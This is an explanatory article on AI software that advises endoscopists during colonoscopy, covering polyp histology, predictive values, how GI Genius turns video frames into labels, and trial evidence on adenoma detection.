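# AI guidance of biopsy decisions and the justification of clinicians' trust in it

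## What is a biopsy for, and where does AI enter the decision?

A biopsy removes tissue from the body so that a laboratory can examine it. Doctors take one when a symptom, a scan or the look of a growth suggests disease and they need to know which disease it is. In the bowel, the term also covers removing a whole small growth, because the growth then goes to the laboratory. Machine-learning software now advises doctors on these decisions during the examination. Its most visible use is in colonoscopy, the inspection of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, where it marks suspected growths on the live video and, in some products, predicts what the laboratory would find. Related tools help doctors choose what to sample in the oesophagus, prostate, skin and breast. A doctor who follows such a prediction may leave a growth inside the patient or discard it untested, so it matters how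 often the prediction is right and what grounds the doctor has for relying on it.

### What the microscope adds

Symptoms and scans can suggest cancer, but a pathologist nearly always makes the diagnosis by looking at cells or tissue under a microscope, according to the American Cancer Society's guidance on biopsies. This diagnosis is called histology. For a polyp, a growth on the inner lining of the bowel, it covers features that are hard to judge by eye. The main ones are the growth pattern, the degree of dysplasia (how closely the tissue resembles cancer), and whether the whole polyp was removed (American Cancer Society, *Your Colon or Rectal Pathology Report*, 2023). Some of the evidence lies below the surface that an endoscope can inspect. For example, one mark of a certain precancerous polyp is a widening of the glands at their base (Uraoka, Yamasaki and colleagues, *Endoscopic Assessment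 and Management of Colorectal Serrated Lesions*, 2026).

Histology also helps determine when the patient should have the next colonoscopy. European, American and British guidelines all base that timing on the size, number and histology of the polyps, according to Gibiino, Binda and colleagues (2025), in *Resect and Retrieve Colorectal Polyps*. Size and number can be assessed during the procedure, but histology requires a laboratory.

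Researchers judge all other diagnoses, including those made by software, against the pathologist's, which is less reliable than that role suggests. Tiny specimens can break up during preparation, or the slice can miss the growth. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 772 growths that endoscopists had removed at four Danish centres, and 34 of them came back as normal tissue. Some of those were presumably real polyps lost in processing. Pathologists also disagree about certain types of growth. *Histopathological Spectrum and Yield of Advanced Neoplasia in Opportunistic Colonoscopy* (2026) cites agreement values between 0.44 and 0.63 for telling one precancerous type from its harmless lookalike, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

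### The examination and the growths

Before a colonoscopy, the patient takes laxatives to empty the bowel. The endoscopist, the doctor or nurse who performs the examination, passes the tube through the anus, pumps in gas or water to open the bowel, and steers the camera to the far end. Much of the searching happens as the endoscopist slowly withdraws the camera and watches the lining on a screen. The examination takes 30 to 45 minutes, according to the NHS's *Colonoscopy* (2026), and the patient is often awake.

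When an endoscopist finds a polyp, they judge its size and type by eye, sometimes under a filtered light that makes blood vessels easier to see. They usually remove a small polyp with a cold snare, a wire loop that closes around it and a millimetre or two of normal tissue and cuts without heat. Suction can then carry the polyp through a channel in the endoscope into a trap. In the studies that Gibiino and colleagues reviewed, endoscopists recovered 92 to 93.9% of polyps, so some already go untested unintentionally. Full results may take a few weeks.

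Most polyps are tiny. In the Danish series 79% were diminutive, meaning 5 mm or smaller. Their type matters more to the patient than their size:

- An adenoma can develop into cancer. The process usually takes 10 to 20 years, according to *Endoscopic Management of Complex Colorectal Polyps* (2022), and only a small minority of adenomas ever complete it.
- A hyperplastic polyp has almost no potential to become cancer, particularly when it is small and sits in the rectosigmoid, the last part of the bowel.
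- A sessile serrated lesion (SSL) is flat and pale, with blurred edges and often a cap of mucus. It looks harmless and can become cancer. Uraoka and colleagues put the share of non-inherited bowel cancers that arise from serrated growths at roughly 15 to 30%.

*Computer-Assisted Versus Unassisted Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (2026) covers 1,827 diminutive polyps from routine practice, of which 61.3% were adenomas, 23.0% hyperplastic polyps and 3.1% SSLs. The studies in Gibiino and colleagues' review found cancer in at most 0.08% of diminutive polyps.

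### What it costs to take tissue

The English screening leaflet *Bowel cancer screening* (2025) gives the risk of perforation, a tear in the bowel wall, as about 1 in 1,700 colonoscopies, and of bleeding that needs a transfusion as about 1 in 2,500. Blackpool Teaching Hospitals' *What is a Colonoscopy?* gives the risk of a complication such as bleeding or perforation as 1 in 1,500 examinations, rising to 1 in 200 if polyps are removed.

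Those figures include large polyps, and small ones are much safer to remove. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Standardized Selective Clipping for Persistent Immediate Bleeding after Cold Snare Polypectomy*, followed 2,176 patients at a Beijing hospital who had polyps of 4 to 9 mm removed by cold snare. Of these patients, 315 needed clips during the procedure to stop persistent oozing. Five of the 2,176 (0.23%) bled later, one of whom needed a transfusion, and none had a perforation. Perforation is more common in the oldest patients. *Prevalence of colonoscopy-related adverse events in older adults aged over 65 years* (2025) gives a pooled rate of 23.8 per 10,000 colonoscopies in people over 80, against 6.7 in those aged 65 to 80.

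So for most patients, the risk of bodily harm is a weak reason to leave a tiny polyp in place, and the sheer number of polyps is a better one. Lagström and colleagues cite an estimate that endoscopists must remove more than 2,000 diminutive polyps to prevent one bowel cancer, and under current practice nearly all of them go to a pathologist. Gibiino and colleagues report estimates that the United States could save between $33 million and over $1 billion a year by not sending such polyps to the laboratory, a range so wide that the estimates must depend heavily on their assumptions.

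A patient with several adenomas on record may also come back sooner for a follow-up colonoscopy, with another course of laxatives and another small risk. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* (Antzoulas, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled analysis in which software that finds more polyps raised the share of patients due for intensive follow-up from 8.4% to 11.3%. Some of the extra patients will benefit, but others will have had growths that would never have caused them problems.

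### Four decisions

Software can inform four decisions here, and they call for different kinds of advice.

The first decision is where to look. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks suspected lesions on the live video, and the endoscopist makes the remaining decisions.

The endoscopist then decides whether to sample a growth or remove it. The choice is easy for a small polyp, because a snare removes all of it while forceps tend to leave part behind. It is harder for large growths. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) guideline *Colorectal polypectomy and endoscopic mucosal resection* (2024) advises against routine forceps samples from growths of 20 mm or more. In a series of 586 such growths, samples revealed severe dysplasia in only 21% of those that had it, and sampling can leave scars that make later removal difficult. The endoscopist needs to know whether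 cancer has begun to invade, because a growth with suspected early invasion should be removed in one piece. In other organs, the decision is often simply whether to take tissue at all, and from which spot.

The third decision is whether to send removed tissue to the laboratory. Under a resect-and-discard strategy, the endoscopist removes a small polyp, records its type from its appearance, and throws it away. Judging a polyp's type from its appearance, without a laboratory test, is called optical diagnosis.

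Finally, the endoscopist may leave the growth alone. This strategy, called leave-in-place, leave-in-situ or diagnose-and-leave, applies to diminutive rectosigmoid polyps that look harmless on optical diagnosis. ESGE already accepts it when the endoscopist is highly confident that the polyp is not an adenoma. It recommends removing all other polyps and sending them for histology, and reserves resect-and-discard for experts.

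Discarding a polyp and leaving it in place both depend on knowing its type, which detection software does not identify. Characterisation software (CADx, for computer-aided diagnosis) predicts the type after training on images of polyps with known diagnoses. NICE, which assesses medical technologies for the English health service, identified ten products for colonoscopy, all of which detect polyps and four of which also characterise them. In *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* (2025), an expert panel accepted characterisation software for describing polyps but judged it not yet ready to determine whether a polyp needs removing.

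GI Genius, the product in the Danish study, both outlines a polyp and labels it "adenoma", "non-adenoma" or "no prediction". The label does not take into account where in the bowel the polyp lies, but the leave-in-place rule depends on location, so the endoscopist has to supply it. There is also no separate label for SSLs. Lagström and colleagues counted SSLs without dysplasia as non-adenomas, so they could score the software as correct when it put a potential cancer precursor in the same class as a hyperplastic polyp. Doctors disagree on how much this matters. Western guidelines favour removing nearly all SSLs, as Uraoka and colleagues describe, while Japanese ones propose removing only those that are at least 10 mm or that the endoscopist suspects are dysplastic.

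### Counting right and wrong labels

Suppose that characterisation software labels 100 polyps, and all of them then go to the laboratory. The numbers below are invented, though the share of adenomas is close to that in the 1,827 real polyps above. For simplicity, none of the polyps are SSLs.

| | Histology: adenoma | Histology: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software label: adenoma | 54 | 8 | 62 |
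| Software label: harmless | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software labels correctly. Here "diseased" means adenoma, so sensitivity is 54 out of 60, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it labels correctly, 32 out of 40, or 80%. Both figures group cases by their true diagnosis, which a researcher knows afterwards. During an examination, an endoscopist has only the label and wants to know whether to believe it. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of "harmless" labels that are correct, 32 out of 38, or 84%. The positive predictive value is the share of "adenoma" labels that are correct, 54 out of 62, or 87%.

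Predictive values depend on what share of the polyps are adenomas. If the same software is used in a clinic where only 30 polyps in 100 are adenomas, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it labels 27 adenomas correctly and 3 wrongly, and 56 harmless polyps correctly and 14 wrongly. The NPV rises to 56 out of 59, or 95%, so about one "harmless" label in twenty is wrong, compared with about one in six in the first clinic. An NPV from another hospital is therefore weak evidence about one's own, unless the mix of polyps is similar.

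The harm from each kind of error also depends on the decision. Under the leave-in-place strategy, missed adenomas are the more serious error. The 6 adenomas labelled "harmless" stay in the bowel (if they are diminutive and in the rectosigmoid), while the 8 harmless polyps labelled "adenoma" are removed, as they probably would have been anyway. Under resect-and-discard, every polyp is removed, so errors mostly affect the timing of the next colonoscopy. A missed adenoma can mean it happens too late, and a harmless polyp labelled "adenoma" can bring it forward unnecessarily. Very occasionally, a discarded polyp contains a cancer that nobody finds.

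For detection, overlooking a growth is again the serious error. A false alarm takes a few seconds of the endoscopist's attention, or leads to an unnecessary removal if the endoscopist believes it. With large growths, either mistake can harm the patient. If the endoscopist mistakes an early cancer for a benign growth, it may be removed in pieces, which makes it hard for the pathologist to tell whether any was left behind. The opposite mistake can lead to a bigger operation than the patient needed.

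In ordinary practice, the laboratory catches many errors about polyp type. An endoscopist who mistakes an adenoma for a hyperplastic polyp, but removes it and sends it to the laboratory, learns of the mistake within weeks. An endoscopist who leaves or discards the polyp may never learn that the label was wrong, so acting on the label has to be justified beforehand.

Researchers can measure how often the software is right, on which polyps and in whose hands, by counting, as in the table. But accuracy alone doesn't justify a particular endoscopist's reliance on it. Two endoscopists might use the same product and leave the same polyp in place because of the same correct label. One has compared the product's labels with histology from her own clinic over several hundred polyps, while the other follows the label because the product came with the new equipment. Only the first has a good reason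 to believe the label, even though the software was equally accurate for both.

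## How does the software turn camera images into advice about tissue?

GI Genius first detects polyps and then characterises them, using neural networks for both. A neural network is a long calculation containing millions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers so that the output for each example image comes close to a known answer. *A novel AI device for real-time optical characterization of colorectal polyps* (Biffi, Salvagnini and colleagues, 2022) describes the characterisation stage in detail, and *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* (Cherubini and Ngo Dinh, 2023) describes the whole device. Both papers come largely from Cosmo, the company that develops GI Genius.

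### One polyp, from video to label

Suppose a 4 mm polyp comes into view as the endoscopist withdraws the camera. The endoscope sends 50 to 60 images, or frames, every second, and GI Genius splits this signal in two. One copy goes straight to the screen, so slow calculations cannot delay the picture the endoscopist steers by. The other goes to the detection network, which searches each frame for regions that look like a polyp and scores them. When a region scores high enough, a green box appears around it on the video.

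If the endoscopist then holds the polyp steadily in view, classification starts automatically. The software cuts out the boxed region with a margin of 50 pixels, rescales it to 512 by 512 pixels, and passes it to the characterisation network. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, where a number near 1 means the image resembles the adenomas in the training data and a number near 0 means it resembles the non-adenomas. Another network grades how clearly the frame shows the polyp, so that blurred frames don't count.

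The software combines many frames because glare or an awkward angle may hide the surface pattern in a single one. To identify which frames show the same polyp, it matches each new box to earlier ones by position, and then by appearance, using a numerical summary of the image. It can therefore keep separate records for two polyps that are on the screen at once.

Until it has enough frames, the software displays "analysing". It then counts each clear frame towards "adenoma" if its score is more than a set margin above 0.5, towards "non-adenoma" if it is more than that margin below 0.5, and towards neither if it falls in between. The screen shows the label that a majority of the clear frames support, or "no prediction" if neither label has a majority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the margin is 0.1 and the software has 40 clear frames. If 24 score above 0.6, the screen shows "adenoma".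 If 18 score above 0.6, 12 score below 0.4 and 10 fall in between, it shows "no prediction".

New frames keep replacing the oldest ones, so the label can change as the endoscopist moves the camera. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) showed 21 endoscopists videos in which the message beside a polyp could change from one frame to the next (*Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*).

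### Who supplies the right answers

The network learns to recognize adenomas from example images, not from a description written by a programmer. During training, a program compares the network's output for an image with the right answer, which people have to supply, and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to shrink the error. It repeats this over many thousands of images.

To label images for detection, people draw boxes around the polyps. Biffi, Antonelli and colleagues (2024) released 60 complete colonoscopy videos for other researchers in *REAL-Colon*. Ten annotation specialists, supervised by gastroenterologists, labelled each polyp frame by frame, working backwards from its removal to its first appearance. This order helps because a polyp is unmistakable with a snare around it but may be only a faint patch when it first comes into view. The specialists drew 351,264 boxes for the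 132 polyps.

For characterisation, the pathologist provides the right answer. Biffi, Salvagnini and colleagues used videos from an international trial that had recorded both the procedures and the laboratory results. They converted each result into one of two labels using the five categories of the Vienna classification. Categories 1 and 2, where the pathologist finds no neoplasia (abnormal new growth) or cannot be sure, became "non-adenoma". Categories 3 to 5, which range from mild dysplasia to cancer that has invaded the layer beneath the lining, became "adenoma". So "adenoma" on the screen can also mean an early cancer. Every frame of a polyp carries the same label, so one laboratory mistake mislabels them all.

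When two polyps lie close together, it can be unclear which polyp a laboratory result belongs to. The team therefore left out polyps that appeared together or in quick succession. This made the labels more reliable but excluded a situation that endoscopists meet in practice.

The team then divided the patients into three groups: 345 for training, 44 for validation (checking and tuning the network during development) and 165 for testing. Dividing by patient rather than by image is important because successive frames of one polyp are nearly identical. If some were in the training set and others in the test set, a network could score well just by recognising that polyp.

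Even then, a test on patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data overstates how well the software will work elsewhere. The endoscopes, pathologists and bowel preparation methods are the same as in training, and a network can come to depend on their peculiarities. The patients may be alike too. Of the 718 patients whose videos Cosmo used to develop its first detection network, 92% were white and six were Asian.

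Tests on external images give mixed results, so a hospital can't tell in advance whether a product will perform worse on them than on internal images. The review *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification* describes a polyp classifier that scored 0.943 on internal images but 0.845 or 0.903 on external ones, depending on the type of light. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The four-category classifier in *Edge Artificial Intelligence Device in Real-Time Endoscopy* had almost the same accuracy on internal and external images, 83.5% and 82.9%.

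A detector's accuracy also depends on the kind of footage used to train it. In a real colonoscopy, 80 to 90% of frames contain no polyp, and many contain glare, blur or instruments. Research collections often consist of selected clips that leave out most of these frames. In *TRUE-Colon*, Doerrich, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors on such clips and then ran them on complete procedures. For one detector, a score for how well its boxes matched the true ones fell from 0.724 to 0.164, where 1 is perfect. The same design reached only 0.384 after training on complete procedures, so part of the fall reflects harder footage, but the choice of training data accounts for much of the rest.

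### Where to draw the line

A network produces a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, which is how high the score must be before the software displays "adenoma" or draws a box. The table uses the same 100 invented polyps as the previous section, 60 of them adenomas, and adds two other thresholds. For simplicity, every polyp gets a label.

| Score needed for "adenoma" | Adenomas missed | Harmless polyps labelled "adenoma" | "Harmless" labels that are correct |
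|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 24 of 26 (92%) |
| 0.5 | 6 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 32 of 38 (84%) |
| 0.7 | 15 of 60 | 3 of 40 | 37 of 52 (71%) |

All three rows use the same network. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 means four fewer adenomas are mislabelled as harmless, but there are eight more false alarms. This is probably worthwhile for a leave-in-place strategy, where missing an adenoma is the more serious error. However, the number of polyps labelled "harmless" also falls from 38 to 26, so fewer can be left in place.

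Detection involves the same trade-off. Test results that the FDA (2026), the American regulator, published with its clearance of the current US version of GI Genius show the balance Cosmo chose. The software marked 60% of the frames that contained a polyp. All 338 polyps in the test had a box in at least one frame, which can be enough if the endoscopist notices it. The software also put false boxes on 1.8% of the polyp-free frames. A colonoscopy has so many frames that this came to about 107 false alarms per patient, of which 97 lasted less than half a second. A lower threshold would mark more of the polyp frames but also produce more false boxes.

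A threshold of 0.2 on one product may not be equivalent to 0.2 on another. When Doerrich and colleagues set all four of their detectors to 0.2, one raised false alarms on 8.2% of polyp-free frames and another on 1.7%. The first detector also found more of the polyp frames, 72% against 45%. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that both raised false alarms on about 4% of frames, the gap shrank to 65% against 57%. Much of the first detector's apparent advantage came from its tendency to assign higher scores.

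### What a confidence score means

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the polyp is an adenoma only if the score is calibrated, which means that about 80% of all polyps scoring about 0.8 turn out to be adenomas. Networks often give overconfident scores, as *Detecting, Localising and Classifying Polyps from Colonoscopy Videos using Deep Learning* (2021) notes. The system described there corrects this after training by rescaling the scores against a separate set of polyps with known diagnoses. Biffi, Salvagnini and colleagues addressed the problem during training with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels so that the network also trains on intermediate cases.

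A calibrated score can still be uninformative. In a clinic where 60% of polyps are adenomas, software that gave every polyp a score of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help distinguish adenomas from other polyps. Calibration also depends on the mix of polyps, for the same reason that the NPV does. Scores calibrated in a clinic where adenomas are common will be too high in one where they are rare.

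GI Genius does not display its scores. Cherubini and Ngo Dinh argue that the endoscopist can gauge the software's confidence from how steady the label is, and they describe "no prediction" as a deliberate part of this design. But a wrong label can also be steady, because the frames all show the same polyp and whatever causes an error in one frame will probably cause it in the next.

Withholding doubtful labels raises accuracy on the rest. *NICE polyp feature classification for colonoscopy screening* (De Carvalho, Kader and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that grades a polyp's colour, blood vessels and surface pattern. (NICE here is a scheme for classifying polyps by eye, not the English health body.) Discarding every score between 0.3 and 0.7 removed less than 15% of the test set and, on one set of videos, raised accuracy for colour from 90.6% to 95.0%.

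However, some kinds of growth are overrepresented among the discarded cases. In the Danish study, GI Genius gave no prediction for 83 of 772 growths. SSLs without dysplasia made up 30% of those 83, but only 12% of all the growths. An accuracy figure that covers only labelled polyps therefore leaves out many of the difficult ones. The proportion left out also varies with the lighting. In Biffi, Salvagnini and colleagues' own test, the software gave no prediction for 6.2% of polyps in white light and 28.1% in filtered blue light.

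### Failures that follow from the design

GI Genius has no label for SSLs because of how its training data were labelled. The Vienna classification counts an SSL without dysplasia as negative for neoplasia, so these lesions were labelled "non-adenoma". Biffi, Salvagnini and colleagues acknowledge the problem and explain that they had too little data to train a reliable third class. SSLs are also hard to identify because their typical features often appear on hyperplastic polyps too, especially in white light, according to *Development and validation of an endoscopic diagnostic model for sessile serrated lesions*. In the Danish study, the software labelled 34 of 89 SSLs without dysplasia "non-adenoma" and 24 "adenoma", and made no prediction for 25.

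Other products classify lesions differently. PolyDeep, a Spanish system tested in *PolyDeep Advance 1* (Davila-Piñón, Pedrido and colleagues, 2025), groups serrated lesions with adenomas as "neoplasia", so the correct label for an SSL is "neoplasia" in PolyDeep but "non-adenoma" in GI Genius. The Asia-Pacific panel found that some studies count SSLs as neoplastic, some count them as non-neoplastic, and a few leave them out. Even a correct "non-adenoma" label from GI Genius therefore does not mean that a lesion is harmless. A "neoplastic" label may also make endoscopists less likely to recognise SSLs. *Impact of CADx on Optical Diagnosis of Serrated and Advanced Colorectal Lesions* (Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did so less often when the software had given that label.

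Cropping is another weakness, because the characterisation network receives a small picture of the polyp without its position. The same picture gets the same score in the rectum as at the far end of the bowel, even though hyperplastic polyps are much more common in the rectosigmoid. At a Singapore hospital, 80.3% of GI Genius's "non-adenoma" labels were correct in the rectosigmoid, but only 54.2% were correct elsewhere in the colon, according to *Real-World Assessment of the Efficacy of Computer-Assisted Diagnosis in Colonoscopy*. Rescaling every crop to the same dimensions also discards most of the information about size, so the endoscopist has to supply both size and location.

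The software also depends on the endoscopist for its pictures. It cannot mark a polyp hidden behind a fold or under stool. Cherubini and Ngo Dinh point out that the endoscopist still has to open the bowel and expose its lining properly. A shaky or distant view delays the label because blurred frames don't count towards it.

The software may also be less reliable for patients unlike those in its training data. *Complementary Roles of Artificial Intelligence and Disease-Specific Optical Diagnosis* notes that Fujifilm did not specifically train its CAD EYE system on growths linked to ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. Good results in ordinary screening are therefore weak evidence for using the system in patients with this disease.

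### What newer systems change

The European version of ColonPRO, the current software for GI Genius, also estimates polyp size, with an accuracy of 87% according to *GI Genius™ intelligent endoscopy module* by Medtronic, which sells the device. It recognises landmarks too, such as the valve between the small and large bowel. Medtronic presents this feature as a way to document the examination, not as an input to the polyp label. The version that the FDA cleared in May 2026 only detects polyps. It alerts American endoscopists with a box and a short sound, and they judge the type of polyp themselves.

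Several research systems give the endoscopist more to check than a diagnosis alone. De Carvalho and colleagues' network describes the colour, vessels and surface pattern separately, so the endoscopist can compare each with the image and draw the conclusion. *EndoFinder* (2025) retrieves similar lesions from a stored collection. *PolypVision* (2026) adds the polyp's shape class, a recommended method of removal and the subtype of adenoma. But its first step still sorts every polyp into adenomatous or hyperplastic, with no category for SSLs.

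Olabintan, Brunori and colleagues (2026) address that problem in *Development of a Novel Real-Time Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy Diagnostic Tool for Colorectal Neoplasia*. They are building a system that sorts polyps into five classes: non-neoplastic growths, low-grade adenomas, high-grade adenomas, sessile serrated lesions (SSLs) and cancers. It will display a probability for each class and a heat map showing which parts of the image most affected the result. If the highlighted area lies outside the polyp, the endoscopist has a reason to disregard the prediction.

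More classes require more examples, and the team plans to use 17,000 lesions from 16 hospitals in eight countries, 10,000 of them from Japan. Three experienced endoscopists review each one. An image keeps its diagnosis only if all three agree with the pathologist. Otherwise, the team removes the diagnosis and uses the image only in an earlier phase of training, in which the network learns to group similar images without being given diagnoses. This protects the network from doubtful labels, but it also means that the labelled examples are ones experts can already recognise, which may limit how far the system can outperform experts on SSLs.

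The first test will use 250 new lesions, 50 from each class. A fifth will be cancers, a much larger share than in ordinary practice, so the predictive values from that test will not apply there.

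## Does AI help doctors find the growths that matter?

An endoscopist has to find a growth before software can label it or a pathologist can examine it. Spada, Cesaro and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Precancerous Colonic Lesions*, cite estimates that endoscopists miss 26% of all adenomas and 9% of advanced ones. An advanced adenoma is at least 10 mm across, severely dysplastic, or villous (with a finger-like growth pattern), and is more likely than other adenomas to become cancer. Trials show fairly clearly that detection software helps endoscopists find more adenomas overall. The evidence that it helps them find more of the advanced adenomas and sessile serrated lesions (SSLs) is much weaker, and no trial has shown that it prevents cancer.

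### Two kinds of trial

In a parallel-group trial, researchers randomly assign each patient to a colonoscopy with or without the software and compare the groups. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. If the groups are large, they should have about the same number of adenomas to find, so a higher ADR with the software suggests that it helped endoscopists find adenomas they would have missed. But a patient with one 3 mm adenoma counts the same as a patient with five large ones, so many trials also report the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy.

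In a back-to-back trial, each patient has two colonoscopies in a row, and the software is randomly assigned to be on or off for the first. The miss rate is the number of adenomas found only in the second examination, divided by the total found across both examinations. If the first examination finds eight adenomas and the second finds two more, the miss rate is 20%. This underestimates the true rate if both examinations miss the same adenoma, for example one behind a fold.

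In both designs, the endoscopist knows whether the software is on, which could bias the search for growths. The pathologist doesn't have to know, so the diagnoses can still be unbiased.

### What the pooled trials show

Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, analyse 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) was higher with software in 42 of the trials. The researchers estimate that GI Genius multiplies ADR by 1.15, Fujifilm's CAD EYE by 1.18 and ENDO-AID by 1.26. With a multiplier of 1.15, an ADR of 35% would rise to about 40%. Endoscopists would then have to use the software on about 19 patients for each additional patient found to have an adenoma.

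In back-to-back trials, endoscopists also missed fewer adenomas when they used AI. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for NICE in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* and found miss rates for five products. With the software, endoscopists missed adenomas at 0.43 to 0.66 times the usual rate, and the reduction was statistically significant for four of the five products. In one pooled analysis in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, the miss rate fell from 35.3% to 16.1%.

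The gains are much smaller for advanced growths. In the same pooled analysis, the share of patients with an advanced adenoma or cancer rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. ACP's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024) describes a review of trials published up to February 2024, in which the average number of such growths found per colonoscopy did not differ with and without AI. *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size* (2026) pools 13 trials that counted polyps by size and finds a modest gain for diminutive polyps and almost none for larger ones. Its authors rate the certainty of their evidence as low or very low. Some of them work for a company that makes one of the systems, but excluding that system did not materially change the result.

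The reviews' findings on SSLs differ. Shinozaki and colleagues estimate that GI Genius raises the share of patients with a detected SSL by 25% and ENDO-AID by 36%. Downes and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement for any product. SSLs are uncommon, and a single trial may find only a few dozen, so the choice of trials and statistical method can change the result.

### EAGLE and the trials that found less

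The most encouraging result for large polyps and SSLs comes from EAGLE, a trial at eight centres in Italy, Poland, Germany and Spain. *A novel cloud-based artificial intelligence for real-time detection of colorectal neoplasia* (Kader, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which tested CADDIE, a system that analyses the video on remote servers. Its developers deliberately included many large polyps and SSLs in the training data, where each type made up more than 10% of polyps, a larger share than in ordinary practice.

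In the EAGLE trial, 22 endoscopists examined 841 patients. The adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom at least one adenoma was found, was 43.2% with the AI software and 35.9% without it. Per 100 colonoscopies, endoscopists found about 12 polyps of 10 mm or more with the software and 5 without it. In total, they found 34 sessile serrated lesions with the software and 11 without it. If other trials confirm these results, the choice of training data could matter a great deal.

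There are several reasons to wait for that confirmation. The counts are small, and the confidence interval for large adenomas runs from 1.03 to 3.6 times as many as in the comparison group. The spread of the SSL counts also implies that some patients in the software group had several each, so the software helped fewer people than the total of 34 suggests. And endoscopists in the comparison group found only 0.62 adenomas per colonoscopy, while the researchers had planned the trial expecting 0.83. The software group reached 0.82, about the level expected without software. The patients may have had fewer adenomas than expected, but if the endoscopists in the comparison group missed an unusual number, the trial would exaggerate the software's benefit.

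The analysis also leaves out 132 of the 973 randomised patients, for reasons such as a poorly cleaned bowel or a withdrawal of the scope that took less than six minutes. The proportion left out was similar in both groups, so this probably didn't favour the software, but it means EAGLE tested the software under good conditions. Odin Medical, which makes CADDIE, funded the trial and helped design it, but independent organisations ran it and analysed the data.

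CADLY2, another 2026 trial, found no clear gain in patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. According to the American Gastroenterological Association's news report *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*, endoscopists at nine specialist centres found adenomas in 34% of patients when using CAD EYE and 31% without it. This difference could easily be due to chance. However, the trial doesn't show that the software is useless. A rough calculation from the published percentages puts the true effect anywhere between a loss of 4 percentage points and a gain of 10, which includes EAGLE's gain of 7.

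CADLY2 also tested CAD EYE's characterisation function, which had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 91%, compared with 90% and about 92% for the expert endoscopists. These figures count sessile serrated lesions as non-neoplastic. When the researchers counted them as neoplastic, sensitivity fell for both the software and the experts. Robert Hüneburg, the trial's first author, said such systems are not yet reliable enough to replace histology in Lynch syndrome.

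In two other recent trials, a stool test had found hidden blood in most or all of the patients. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at four Taiwanese hospitals with high ADRs. Spada and colleagues tested GI Genius at three Italian centres with experienced endoscopists. For each result, the table gives the figure with the software first.

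| Trial | Patients analysed | ADR | Large or advanced growths | SSLs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kader and colleagues | 841 | 43.2% v 35.9% | 12 v 5 large polyps per 100 colonoscopies | 8 v 3 per 100 colonoscopies |
| AGA on CADLY2 | 733 | 34% v 31%, not significant | No significant difference in advanced adenomas | No significant difference |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1,356 | 58.5% v 53.3%, not significant | 26 v 24 advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies | In 4.3% v 4.8% of patients |
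| Spada and colleagues | 1,009 | 67.6% v 59.8% | Advanced adenomas in 21.3% v 20.5% of patients | In 18.2% v 18.3% of patients |

In the Italian data, endoscopists found 922 adenomas with the software and 675 without, in groups of almost equal size. Of the 247 extra adenomas, 238 were diminutive. A Spanish trial with 3,213 patients, the largest in Shinozaki and colleagues' analysis, found no gain even in the adenoma detection rate. Endoscopists found advanced adenomas or cancers in 34.8% of patients with the software and 34.6% without, according to HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate*.

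### Why the results differ

The software may add little when endoscopists are already skilled. In CADLY2, they took about 15 minutes to withdraw the camera, which gave them plenty of time to spot polyps unaided. The Taiwanese results also fit this explanation. Among junior endoscopists, who had done fewer than 2,000 procedures, ADR was 47.9% without the software and 58.0% with it. Among senior endoscopists, the published counts imply an ADR of about 55% without it and 59% with it. But the groups were small, so the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

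Endoscopists' experience may reduce the software's benefit, but it can't account for all the trials that found none. The endoscopists in Spada and colleagues' study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and found adenomas in nearly 60% of patients unaided, yet the software still raised that rate by 8 points. Shinozaki and colleagues also found a broadly similar gain when they included only trials with experienced endoscopists.

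Experience is an even weaker explanation for what happens in routine care. In a pragmatic trial, Stanford University introduced GI Genius into ordinary practice without selecting endoscopists or training them intensively. The 24 endoscopists used the software in 97% of colonoscopies, but their detection did not improve. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, point out that Stanford's average adenoma detection rate was already high, but that the endoscopists with the lowest rates still had room to improve. They also cite two pooled analyses of routine-care studies that found little or no benefit, although individual studies in Singapore and New Zealand found a benefit.

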